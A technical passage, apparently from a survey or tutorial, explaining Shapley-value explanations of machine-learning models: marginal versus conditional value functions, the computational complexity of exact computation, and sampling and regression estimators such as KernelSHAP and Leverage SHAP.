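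The marginal and conditional versions agree for every model only if the features are independent. Researchers have used both, sometimes under the same name. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, among other choices. It lists SHAP with either kind of averaging, but KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose estimator, with only the marginal kind. According to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020), Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. The marginal average replaced it under the simplifying assumption that features are independent.

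### Two correlated features, one of them unused

Suppose two features each equal 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they match in 90% of cases. The model returns the first feature's value and ignores the second. Both features equal 1 in the input to be explained, and the baseline is 0 for both.

| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with no features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with feature 1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
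| Value with feature 2 only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of feature 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ because of one coalition, in which feature 2 is present and feature 1 is absent. The marginal version draws feature 1 without regard to feature 2, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version considers only cases in which feature 2 equals 1, and feature 1 also equals 1 in 90% of those, so the average output is 0.9. Feature 2 therefore raises the expected output by 0.4 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, which gives it a conditional Shapley value of 0.2. If the two features always matched, each would have a conditional value of 0.25.

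The marginal version has a different weakness, which appears once a model behaves oddly on inputs that never occur. Suppose the two features always match, and change the model to

$$f = x_1 + 4\,x_1(1 - x_2)$$

The added term is zero whenever the features match, so the new model returns the same output as the old one on every real input. But the marginal value function combines feature 1 from the input with feature 2 from a background row, and half of these combinations are the impossible input (1, 0), where the output is 5. This changes the marginal Shapley values from 0.5 and 0 to 1.5 and −1. The conditional values stay at 0.25 each, because conditional averages never include the impossible input.

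### The dispute over absent features

The argument for marginal values is that they describe the function. A feature that the model ignores always receives zero, so a nonzero value means the model uses that feature. The drawback is that the averages include outputs on inputs unlike any in the data. Training does not constrain those outputs, so they may have little to do with how the model behaves in use.

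Conditional values avoid such inputs but mix the function's behaviour with correlations in the data. A lender's model might use an applicant's postcode and ignore ethnicity. If the two are correlated, conditional values can attribute part of a refusal to ethnicity, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses ethnicity. Marginal values would give ethnicity zero, but the auditor might then miss that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

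Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version, arguing that it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They treat several other choices as approximations to it. Their argument is persuasive if a coalition's value should be the best prediction from partial information, but someone who wants to know how the function responds when its inputs change has no reason to accept that premise.

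In practice, though, marginal averages are easier to compute, because they require only some rows of data. Conditional averages require a second model of how the features depend on one another, because often no row in the dataset matches the input on all the features of a large coalition. This second model introduces its own errors. Training a classifier does not produce such a model, as Van den Broeck and colleagues note, which is one reason practitioners often assume independence.

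Marginal or baseline values suit questions about whether and how a model uses a feature, while conditional values suit questions about how much knowing the feature's value helps predict the output. An estimator that is accurate for one kind can be badly wrong for the other. In the table above, feature 2's exact marginal value differs from its conditional value by 0.2.

### How the background data change an explanation

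A user who has settled on marginal values must still choose the background data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated explanations of the same prediction differ. They call having several different explanations for one prediction "explanation multiplicity".

The researchers used four datasets: two on credit risk, one on diabetes and one on income, with between 392 and 45,960 rows and between 8 and 16 features. On each they trained a decision tree, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. In the main comparison they kept the trained model fixed and explained each test case five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows, a number commonly used in the official SHAP documentation. For each case, they compared all ten pairs of explanations to check whether both ranked the same features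 highest.

The highest-ranked features often differed between runs. For an FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks, with random background rows, the set of the top three features differed in 24% of pairs of runs on the income data, 28% on the smaller credit dataset, 30% on the diabetes data and 49% on the larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, and for 67.7% of the test cases it was not the same in all five runs. The top feature differed in only 5.9% of pairs on the diabetes data and 4.4% on the smaller credit dataset.

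The attributions themselves changed little. By the usual measure of distance, almost no pair of attribution lists was farther apart than the threshold Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly reallocating credit. But small changes can reorder features whose attributions are close together, and a person who reads only the ranking will notice the new order. For one loan applicant, whom the network gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, the number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. No feature was among the applicant's top three in more than three of the five runs.

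More background data reduced disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the sample from 100 to 1,600 rows lowered the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced disagreement to about zero. But larger samples take longer. Even with 100 rows, a single set of explanations for the 9,000 Give Me Some Credit test cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

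The background does not account for all of the variation. On the smaller credit dataset, the neural networks still showed disagreement of about 9% to 13% under most sampling methods, even with all training rows as background. That dataset has 16 features, and the estimator sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, so part of the variation is estimation error. The other three datasets have 8 or 10 features, few enough for the estimator to cover every coalition, so the background is the likelier source there. However, the researchers warn that they did not control all of the software's internal randomness and do not attribute all the variation to the background.

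They also tested a more stable background, in which K-means clustering replaces the training data with 100 representative points. Repeated runs then agreed closely with one another but often not with an explanation based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background was random rows. The clustered points define a different value function and therefore a different exact Shapley value, so an estimate can be highly repeatable without approximating the value its user has in mind.

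Conditional estimates also varied. On the diabetes data, the set of top three features was identical in 83.9% of pairs with a conditional estimator and 77.0% with a marginal one, averaged over two neural networks. The two estimators had different settings, so this comparison does not show that conditional values are inherently more stable.

### When exact computation is hard

Going through every coalition takes exponential time. Complexity theorists study whether a faster algorithm could finish in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

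NP is the class of yes-or-no questions about whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution is easy to check. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in that class. Most researchers believe that neither NP-hard nor #P-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms, and they regard #P-hard problems as harder.

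If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional Shapley values coincide. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, in this case, computing the Shapley values for any model is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to polynomial factors, so one is tractable exactly when the other is. One direction of the proof follows from completeness. The attributions add up to the model's output minus its expected output, so anyone who knows the attributions can calculate the expected output.

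The other direction uses a random coalition. Hold feature *i* at its actual value, and let each of the other *N* − 1 features keep its actual value with probability *q* and otherwise take a random value from its distribution. The features are still independent, so by assumption the expected output is computable. It equals

$$E(q) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} q^k (1-q)^{N-1-k}\, V_k$$

where *V_k* is the sum of the values of all coalitions with *i* and *k* other features. Computing *E*(*q*) for *N* different values of *q* gives *N* linear equations, and solving them gives every *V_k*. The same procedure with feature *i* absent gives the corresponding sums without it. The differences between the two sets of sums, averaged within each coalition size and then over the sizes, are the Shapley value. The calculation never examines a coalition individually.

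Given this equivalence, both expected outputs and Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees such as random forests. Both are #P-hard to compute for logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid activations and general logical formulas.

The result for logistic regression surprised the researchers because the model is so simple. It applies when the explained output is a probability. The log odds are a linear function of the features, so each of their Shapley values takes one multiplication to compute. The difficulty comes from the curve that converts log odds to probabilities. If the weights are large, the curve resembles a step, and its average over all inputs is roughly a count of how many combinations of weights exceed a threshold.

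The positive results also hold for a fixed baseline, because a baseline is a distribution that gives each feature one value with certainty. The hardness proof does not carry over directly, because the expected output then takes only a single model evaluation. The proof therefore does not establish how hard the Shapley values are to compute in this case.

Conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute when features are dependent, even for a model that only returns one of its features, as in the example of the two correlated features. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, for such models, deciding whether a conditional Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard if the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, where all other features depend on a single one and are otherwise independent. Computing the values is #P-hard if the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset. Marginal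 values are trivial to compute for these models, because the feature that the model returns receives its value minus its average and every other feature receives zero.

### Linear models, maxima and trees

Even when exact Shapley values are hard to compute for a class of models in general, a smaller class within it may have structure that an algorithm can use to compute them efficiently.

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature *i* is *w_i*(*x_i* − E[*X_i*]), which is the fixed-baseline formula with the feature's average as the baseline.

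The maximum of several numbers, which image classifiers compute in their max-pooling layers, does have interactions, but they are simple enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 4 and the baseline is zero. Any of the three inputs can raise the output from 0 to 1, so this step is an OR model of three features and each receives 1/3. Only the inputs 2 and 4 can raise it from 1 to 2, so they receive 1/2 each. Only the input 4 can raise it from 2 to 4, so it receives all of that increase. The Shapley values are therefore 1/3, 5/6 and 17/6, which add up to 4. For *N* inputs, this method only requires sorting them and adding up the shares. It applies to a single maximum, not to a whole network that contains one.

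Decision trees are the most important case in practice. TreeSHAP, developed by Lundberg and others, computes Shapley values for trees in polynomial time. It relies on each input ending up in exactly one leaf, which makes a tree's output a sum over leaves of the leaf's value times an indicator that equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf. By linearity, an algorithm can compute Shapley values for each leaf separately and add them up.

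For a single leaf and a single background row, only the features tested on the path to the leaf matter. If both the input and the background row pass a feature's tests, the feature makes no difference. If neither passes them, no coalition reaches the leaf. In the remaining cases, let *a* be the number of features whose tests only the input passes, so that they must be present, and *b* the number whose tests only the background row passes, so that they must be absent. The indicator changes from 0 to 1 when the last of the *a* features arrives before any of the *b*. It changes back when the first of the *b* features arrives after that. Counting the orders gives

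$$\phi_{\text{present}} = \frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{absent}} = -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

for each feature of the two kinds. The algorithm multiplies these by the leaf's value.

For example, a tree returns 0 if *x*₁ is 0, 4 if only *x*₁ is 1, and 10 if both features are 1. The input is (1, 1) and the background row is (0, 0). The leaf with value 10 requires both features to be present and gives 5 to each. The leaf with value 4 requires the first to be present and the second absent, so it gives 2 to the first and −2 to the second. Adding these contributions gives Shapley values of 7 and 3. Averaging the Shapley values over background rows gives exact marginal values.

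TreeSHAP also has a path-dependent variant, which needs no background rows. When the tree tests an absent feature, this variant follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. A leaf's indicator then becomes a product with one factor for each feature on its path. Multiplying out a polynomial with these factors groups coalitions by size, so the algorithm does not have to list every coalition. Sarpong and Commey give the running time as proportional to *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves and *D* the depth.

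Path-dependent values can differ from conditional ones, though users sometimes confuse the two. In the correlated example, a tree that returns feature 1 splits once, on that feature. If only feature 2 is present, the path-dependent variant weights both branches equally and obtains 0.5, whereas the true conditional expectation is 0.9. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that the algorithm published in 2020 does not compute exact conditional values, although it was claimed to. Their #P-hardness result for datasets implies that no repair could make it do so in polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

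### Logical circuits and the limits of approximation

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) extended the result for trees to a larger class of classifiers, again with independent features. These are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with two restrictions. The inputs to an AND gate must not share any features (decomposability), and no two inputs to an OR gate may be true at the same time (determinism). Every binary decision tree converts easily into such a circuit, and some of these circuits are exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree.

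Arenas and colleagues give the example of a circuit that accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result, or lacks one but has both a new framework and nice applications. If each property has a probability of 1/2, the chance of acceptance is 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 5/16. Probabilities multiply at the AND gates because the inputs share no features, and they add at the OR gate because its inputs exclude each other. Arenas and colleagues do a similar calculation for each coalition size, from the bottom of the circuit to the top, and obtain exact Shapley values in polynomial time. If either restriction is dropped, the problem is #P-hard.

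Arenas and colleagues also asked whether Shapley values are easier to approximate. Exactly counting the satisfying assignments of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs, is #P-hard, but a randomised algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. They prove that no such algorithm exists for the Shapley values of these formulas under widely held assumptions, even if the formula contains no negations and each AND joins at most two features. Asking only for a ranking does not avoid the problem, because deciding which of two features has the larger Shapley value is also intractable for DNF formulas without negations.

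### Tensor networks and narrow neural networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extended exact computation to a more expressive kind of model. A model whose features take a limited number of values is in principle a table with one entry for every possible input. The table is far too large to store, but a tensor network can represent it with many small arrays. Summing over the indices that the arrays share, called contraction, recovers the entries. In a tensor train, the arrays form a chain with one array per feature, and each entry is a product of matrices.

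The marginal Shapley value depends on the model, the distribution of the features and the weights of the coalitions. Marzouk and colleagues express all three as tensor networks. The weights fit into a small tensor train because they depend only on the coalition's size, which can be computed by counting members one feature at a time. Contracting the combined network gives exact Shapley values. This can be slow for an arbitrary network, but for tensor trains it takes polynomial time, and with enough parallel processors the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The result also covers linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles, which can be converted to tensor trains, and it allows some forms of dependence between features.

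Marzouk and colleagues studied binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. Computing exact marginal Shapley values takes polynomial time if the network's width is bounded, but remains hard even if its depth is constant. A counting argument suggests why bounding the width helps. A program that reads the features one by one needs to store only a running total for each neuron in the first layer. With *N* features, each total can take *N* + 1 values, so *w* neurons have at most (*N* + 1)^*w* combinations of totals. For a fixed width, this number is polynomial in *N*, and further layers do not increase it. If each neuron also needs only a small number of matching inputs to switch on, the count can stop at that number, and they prove that exact computation is then efficient even for very large networks.

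Most networks in use are neither binarized nor narrow, so these results do not make computing their exact Shapley values tractable. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) lists other specialised algorithms for nearest-neighbour methods, graph neural networks, Gaussian processes and linear models, but treats estimation as the only option for a general model with many features.

| Model | Value function | Exact computation | Source |
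|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, trees, tree ensembles | Independent features | Polynomial | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Deterministic, decomposable circuits | Independent features | Polynomial | Arenas and colleagues |
| Logistic regression (probabilities), sigmoid networks | Independent features | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| DNF formulas | Independent features | #P-hard | Arenas and colleagues |
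| Models that return one feature | Conditional, naive Bayes | NP-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Models that return one feature | Conditional, rows of a dataset | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Tensor trains | Marginal | Polynomial | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Binarized networks of bounded width | Marginal | Polynomial | Marzouk and colleagues |

### What "polynomial time" can mean

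Quite different algorithms for Shapley values are described as running in polynomial time. TreeSHAP and the tensor-train algorithm each compute exact Shapley values for its own value function, with no error beyond rounding, but only for a restricted class of models.

Sampling works for any model and, with high probability, gives an estimate within a chosen distance of the exact value. The number of evaluations needed is polynomial in the accuracy required. This is consistent with the negative result of Arenas and colleagues, which concerns error as a percentage of the Shapley value, whereas the usual sampling guarantees limit the absolute error. If the output ranges from 0 to 1 and a feature's Shapley value is 0.0001, an estimate of −0.005 meets an absolute tolerance of 0.01 but has the wrong sign.

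Other algorithms run in polynomial time but do not bound their error. DASP, by Ancona and colleagues, takes a polynomial number of network evaluations, but its accuracy depends on how well its simplifying assumptions hold for the given network. An algorithm can also compute Shapley values that are exact for a substitute model but wrong for the original where the two models differ. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), for example, trains a tensor network to imitate a model of graph-structured data and computes Shapley values from the tensor network. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph if the tensor network is simple enough.

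*Verified SHAP* (2026) instead seeks provable bounds on a neural network's exact marginal Shapley values. Such bounds hold with certainty, unlike sampling guarantees, which have a small probability of failing. But since exact computation is #P-hard, no method is likely to make them arbitrarily tight for every network in polynomial time.

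## Estimating Shapley values by sampling and regression

When a network has dozens or hundreds of features, practitioners usually evaluate a limited number of coalitions and estimate the Shapley values from those. The estimators in this section need only the coalitions' values, not access to the model's internals, so they work with a baseline, marginal or conditional value function. They differ in which coalitions they evaluate and how they turn the results into attributions.

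### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. Castro, Gómez and Tejada published this method in 2009 for cooperative games in general. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the *N* features, with every order equally likely.
2. Start from the baseline and add the features one at a time in that order, running the model after each addition.
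3. Record how much the output changes when each feature is added.
4. Repeat with more orders and average the changes recorded for each feature.

Every order starts at the empty coalition and ends at the full one, so each new order takes *N* − 1 further evaluations. For the Parkinson's network with 18 features, 100 orders take 1,702 evaluations, less than 1% of the number required to compute the exact values.

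The estimate is unbiased because a feature's Shapley value is defined as the expected change in output when the feature is added in a random order. It can still be far off if few orders are sampled. The estimates also satisfy completeness exactly, since the changes within each order add up to the full output minus the baseline output.

The orders are independent, so averaging *M* of them divides the variance by *M*. If one order has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average is

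$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

In the four-feature neuron, A adds 2 to the output in 18 of the 24 possible orders. It adds 1 in the four orders where D and exactly one of B and C come before it, and nothing in the two orders where only D does. The mean is (18 × 2 + 4 × 1)/24 = 5/3, as before, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{18 \cdot 2^2 + 4 \cdot 1^2}{24} - \left(\frac{5}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{19}{6} - \frac{25}{9} = \frac{7}{18}$$

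The standard deviation is therefore about 0.62, and the standard error after 100 orders is about 0.062, or 4% of A's Shapley value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that would take 10,000 orders.

A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, turns this into a guarantee. If every marginal contribution lies in an interval of width *R*, then with probability at least 1 − δ all *N* estimates are within ε of the exact values once

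$$M \ge \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

The guarantee holds whenever the orders are independent and the range of the contributions is known. For a model with 100 features that outputs a probability, contributions lie between −1 and 1, and about 6,600 orders are enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of features adds only about 550 orders, though each order is also twice as long. Fewer orders are usually enough, because most contributions are much smaller than the range allows.

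Pairing each order with its reverse makes the estimate more accurate without requiring more model evaluations. As with the correction to occlusion described earlier, each feature receives half of its pair interactions, so a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. In the neuron, which has three-way interactions, the average of A's contributions over an order and its reverse has a variance of 5/36, compared with 7/36 for two independent orders.

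### The Shapley values as a least-squares fit

In permutation sampling, each evaluation contributes to the estimates of only two features, the one just added and the next one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses every evaluation for every feature. It relies on a theorem that Charnes and others published in 1988: the Shapley values are the numbers *x*₁, …, *x_N* that minimise

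$$\sum_{0<|S|<N} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N x_i = v(F)$$

with the weights

$$w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{s}\, s\,(N-s)}$$

This weighted regression predicts each coalition's value by adding up its members' attributions. It correctly predicts zero for the empty coalition, and the constraint makes its prediction for the full coalition correct too. The weight formula would give both coalitions infinite weight.

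To see why the solution is the Shapley value, consider raising *x_i* slightly and lowering *x_j* by the same amount, which keeps the total fixed. At the minimum, this cannot reduce the error. Coalitions that contain both features or neither are unaffected. The remaining coalitions come in pairs, *T* ∪ {*i*} and *T* ∪ {*j*}, where *T* contains neither feature. Setting the derivative to zero gives

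$$\sum_{T} w(|T|+1)\Bigl[(x_i - x_j) - \bigl(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr)\Bigr] = 0$$

The weights in this sum add up to 1/*N*. For each size *t* from 0 to *N* − 2, there are as many sets *T* as ways to choose *t* features from *N* − 2, and multiplying this number by *w*(*t* + 1) always gives 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)). There are *N* − 1 sizes, so

$$x_i - x_j = \sum_T \frac{|T|!\,(N-|T|-2)!}{(N-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

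Subtracting the Shapley formula for *j* from the one for *i* gives the same expression. The value of *T* ∪ {*i*} has a plus sign in the formula for *i*, where *i* joins *T*, and a minus sign in the formula for *j*, where *j* joins *T* ∪ {*i*}. Subtraction turns the minus into a plus, so the two weights add up to the fraction above. The regression solution and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences between features and the same total, so they are identical.

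In the neuron, coalitions of one or three features have a weight of 1/12, and pairs have a weight of 1/24. For A and B, the formula gives 4 × (1/12 + 1/24 + 0 + 1/12) = 5/6, which is the difference between their Shapley values of 5/3 and 5/6. The theorem holds for any value function, even one that an additive model fits badly, so it does not guarantee fidelity.

### Sampling and regularisation in KernelSHAP

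The full regression has an equation for every coalition, so solving it exactly takes as many evaluations as the original formula. KernelSHAP instead draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and solves the regression for this sample. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 18 features, any given coalition of one feature is 12,870 times as likely to be drawn as any given coalition of nine, and about 31% of the sampled coalitions have 1 or 17 features.

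The estimate becomes exact once the sample covers every coalition, a property called consistency. Before that, it can have a small bias, because the fit depends on which coalitions are in the sample. Covert and Lee proposed an unbiased variant in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), but removing the bias made the estimates noisier. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), Musco and Witter reported that the variant was less accurate than the original.

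With few evaluations per feature, the regression itself can be unstable. A common remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large attributions. It makes the estimates less sensitive to the sample but introduces a bias. The bias is easiest to calculate for a ridge penalty, which adds α times the sum of the squared attributions. If the sample covers every coalition, moving away from the Shapley values without changing the total increases the regression error by exactly

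$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \phi_i)^2$$

Adding the ridge penalty and minimising gives

$$x_i = \frac{v(F)}{N} + \frac{1}{1 + \alpha N}\left(\phi_i - \frac{v(F)}{N}\right)$$

The penalty moves every attribution towards an equal split of the total. With α = 1/4 in the neuron, A's attribution falls from 1.67 to 1.08 and D's rises from −1.33 to −0.42, even though the regression includes all sixteen coalitions. More evaluations can't remove this bias unless the penalty shrinks as the sample grows.

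An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute attributions, can set small attributions to exactly zero. Some programs use it to select features and then refit the regression with only those. The attributions must still add up to the same total, so the selected features also receive the credit for the features left out. An attribution of zero from such a program doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

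### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Most implementations improve on basic KernelSHAP by evaluating each sampled coalition *S* together with its complement, the features not in *S*. In Musco and Witter's experiments on how error changes with sample size, this pairing reduced their estimator's error by a factor of about four or more in every setting. Practitioners used the technique for years without a general explanation of why it works so well.

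*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* provides one. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(F \setminus S)}{2} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(F \setminus S)}{2}$$

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part. For a feature *i* and a coalition *S* without it, let *T* be the coalition of all features that are neither *i* nor in *S*. The complement of *S* is then *T* ∪ {*i*}, and the complement of *S* ∪ {*i*} is *T*. An even function gives a coalition and its complement the same value, so the marginal contribution of *i* to *T* is the negative of its marginal contribution to *S*. The two have equal weight in the Shapley formula, so they cancel, and the even part contributes nothing. Earlier researchers had found this in formulas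 for the Shapley value based on Fourier coefficients.

Paired sampling removes the even part from the regression as well. If the fit misses the odd part by *a* and the even part by *b* at coalition *S*, its total error is *a* + *b* there and −*a* + *b* at the complement. The squared errors add up to

$$(a+b)^2 + (-a+b)^2 = 2a^2 + 2b^2$$

The product *ab* cancels, so the regression fits the two parts separately and the even part can't distort the attributions. This requires the two coalitions in a pair to have equal weight, as they do in KernelSHAP. Without pairing, an even part that the additive model can't fit acts as noise.

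Adding pair interactions to a paired additive regression therefore doesn't change the estimated Shapley values. As Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025, this makes KernelSHAP with paired sampling exact for models with no interactions beyond pairs, provided the sample is large enough to determine the attributions.

Pairing isn't guaranteed to help. A sample of *m* coalitions contains only *m*/2 independent pairs, so if the even part is small, *m* independent coalitions may provide more information. But in the paper's tests with 10,000 evaluations, sampling without pairs was less accurate on every dataset.

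### Leverage-score sampling

Musco and Witter changed the probabilities with which KernelSHAP draws coalitions. In a regression, an observation's leverage score measures how much it can influence the fit, and sampling in proportion to these scores is a well-studied way to shrink a large regression. Calculating the scores usually requires going through every observation, which here means every coalition. But Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a coalition of size *s* is simply

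$$\ell(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

once the constraint on the total has been built into the regression. All coalitions of one size together have a score of 1, so every size is equally likely. Their algorithm, Leverage SHAP, in effect draws a size from 1 to *N* − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. With 18 features, coalitions of 1 or 17 features make up about 12% of the sample, compared with KernelSHAP's 31%. Each coalition's weight in the regression is divided by its probability of selection, so that the smaller problem still approximates the full one. The algorithm also uses pairs and avoids evaluating the same coalition twice.

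The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate's regression error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error. The number of evaluations this takes is proportional to

$$N \log\frac{N}{\delta} + \frac{N}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

A low regression error matters because it limits the distance from the exact Shapley values:

$$\sum_i (x_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2$$

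Here γ is the error left by the best additive fit divided by the variation that the fit captures. It is about 0.21 for the neuron. If a model has no interactions, γ is zero and the estimates are exact, but strong interactions can make γ large, which weakens the guarantee. In Musco and Witter's tests, all the regression estimators became less accurate as γ rose. The bound assumes no particular structure in the model, but it can't be stated in this relative form if all the Shapley values are equal, as in the AND and OR models, because the denominator of γ is then zero.

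Musco and Witter compared the estimators on gradient-boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values. The table shows the median error over 100 runs with ten evaluations per feature. The error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared Shapley values.

| Dataset | Features | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
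| Independent | 60 | 0.021 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.041 | 0.0085 | 0.0048 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.088 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

The library version already uses pairs and avoids repeated coalitions, and these refinements account for most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP. The new probabilities cut the error by a further 43% to 49% on these datasets. Because the measure is squared, an error of 0.0092 means the estimates are off by about 10% of the overall size of the Shapley values. The tested program fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, so the proof does not cover it exactly, though Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold.

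### Surrogates that include interactions

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP fit an additive model to the coalition values. Other estimators fit a richer model whose Shapley values are easy to compute. If this surrogate approximates the value function accurately, its Shapley values are good estimates of the value function's.

*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) introduced SVAkADD, which adds interactions among up to *k* features to the regression and uses the same weights as KernelSHAP. With 14 features, the surrogate has 105 unknowns for *k* = 2 and 469 for *k* = 3, far fewer than the 16,384 coalitions. A larger *k* lets the surrogate fit the data more closely, but the regression then needs more evaluations to have a unique solution.

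Pelegrina and colleagues proved that for *k* up to 3 the surrogate's Shapley values are exact once the regression includes every coalition, even if the model has interactions among more than *k* features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* describes a similar theorem for PolySHAP, another 2026 method, that covers any choice of interactions. These results hold because the additive fit is a projection of the value function onto the space of additive models. Projecting first onto a larger space that contains the additive models, and then onto the additive models, gives the same additive fit as projecting onto them directly. Neither theorem bounds the error when only some coalitions are sampled.

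Pelegrina and colleagues tested SVAkADD on datasets with 9 to 14 features. It generally did best with *k* = 3 and converged slowly with *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. This may be partly because pair interactions add little when a sample contains many complementary coalitions. Their samples did, because they included every coalition with one, two, *N* − 2 or *N* − 1 features. SVAkADD approached the exact values faster than KernelSHAP on four of the six datasets in the main comparison. KernelSHAP did better on Titanic and Breast Cancer until SVAkADD caught up at larger budgets.

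The number of possible interactions grows quickly, and with 100 features there are already 161,700 sets of three. OddSHAP, the method that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces, includes only a selection of them. It describes the value function with Fourier terms, one for each set *T* of features:

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

The term equals 1 if the coalition contains an even number of *T*'s members and −1 if it contains an odd number. It belongs to the odd part of the value function exactly when *T* has an odd number of members. OddSHAP works as follows:

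1. Evaluate a sample of *m* coalitions in complementary pairs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results and find the largest Fourier terms of odd size in the fitted trees.
3. Run the KernelSHAP regression with one term per feature plus the selected terms, for a total of about *m*/10.
4. Compute the Shapley values from the fitted coefficients β:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

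With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' own Shapley values. The full procedure is consistent, but it has no error bound for smaller samples. Excluding model evaluations, its running time grows with the cube of *m*, so the authors recommend capping the number of interactions for large budgets.

RegressionMSR instead uses boosted trees as a surrogate for the model. Because Shapley values are linear, the model's values equal the surrogate's values plus those of the difference between the model and the surrogate. RegressionMSR computes the surrogate's values with TreeSHAP and estimates the values of the difference by sampling. A better fit leaves a smaller difference to estimate, and the correction makes the result consistent even if trees fit the model poorly.

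### Choosing coalitions for the accuracy they add

This correction is also the basis of a more general analysis by Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. With a surrogate *h* and *m* sampled coalitions, the corrected estimate has the form

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(h) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} c_i(S_t)\,\bigl[v(S_t) - h(S_t)\bigr]$$

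where the factor *c_i* combines a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula with its probability of selection. They showed that the main part of the error has this form for many estimators that seem unrelated, including KernelSHAP, where the surrogate is implicit in the regression. An estimator's accuracy then depends mainly on how it samples and on how well its surrogate fits. Unbiased KernelSHAP corresponds to a surrogate that is zero everywhere, so its error depends on the full size of the outputs.

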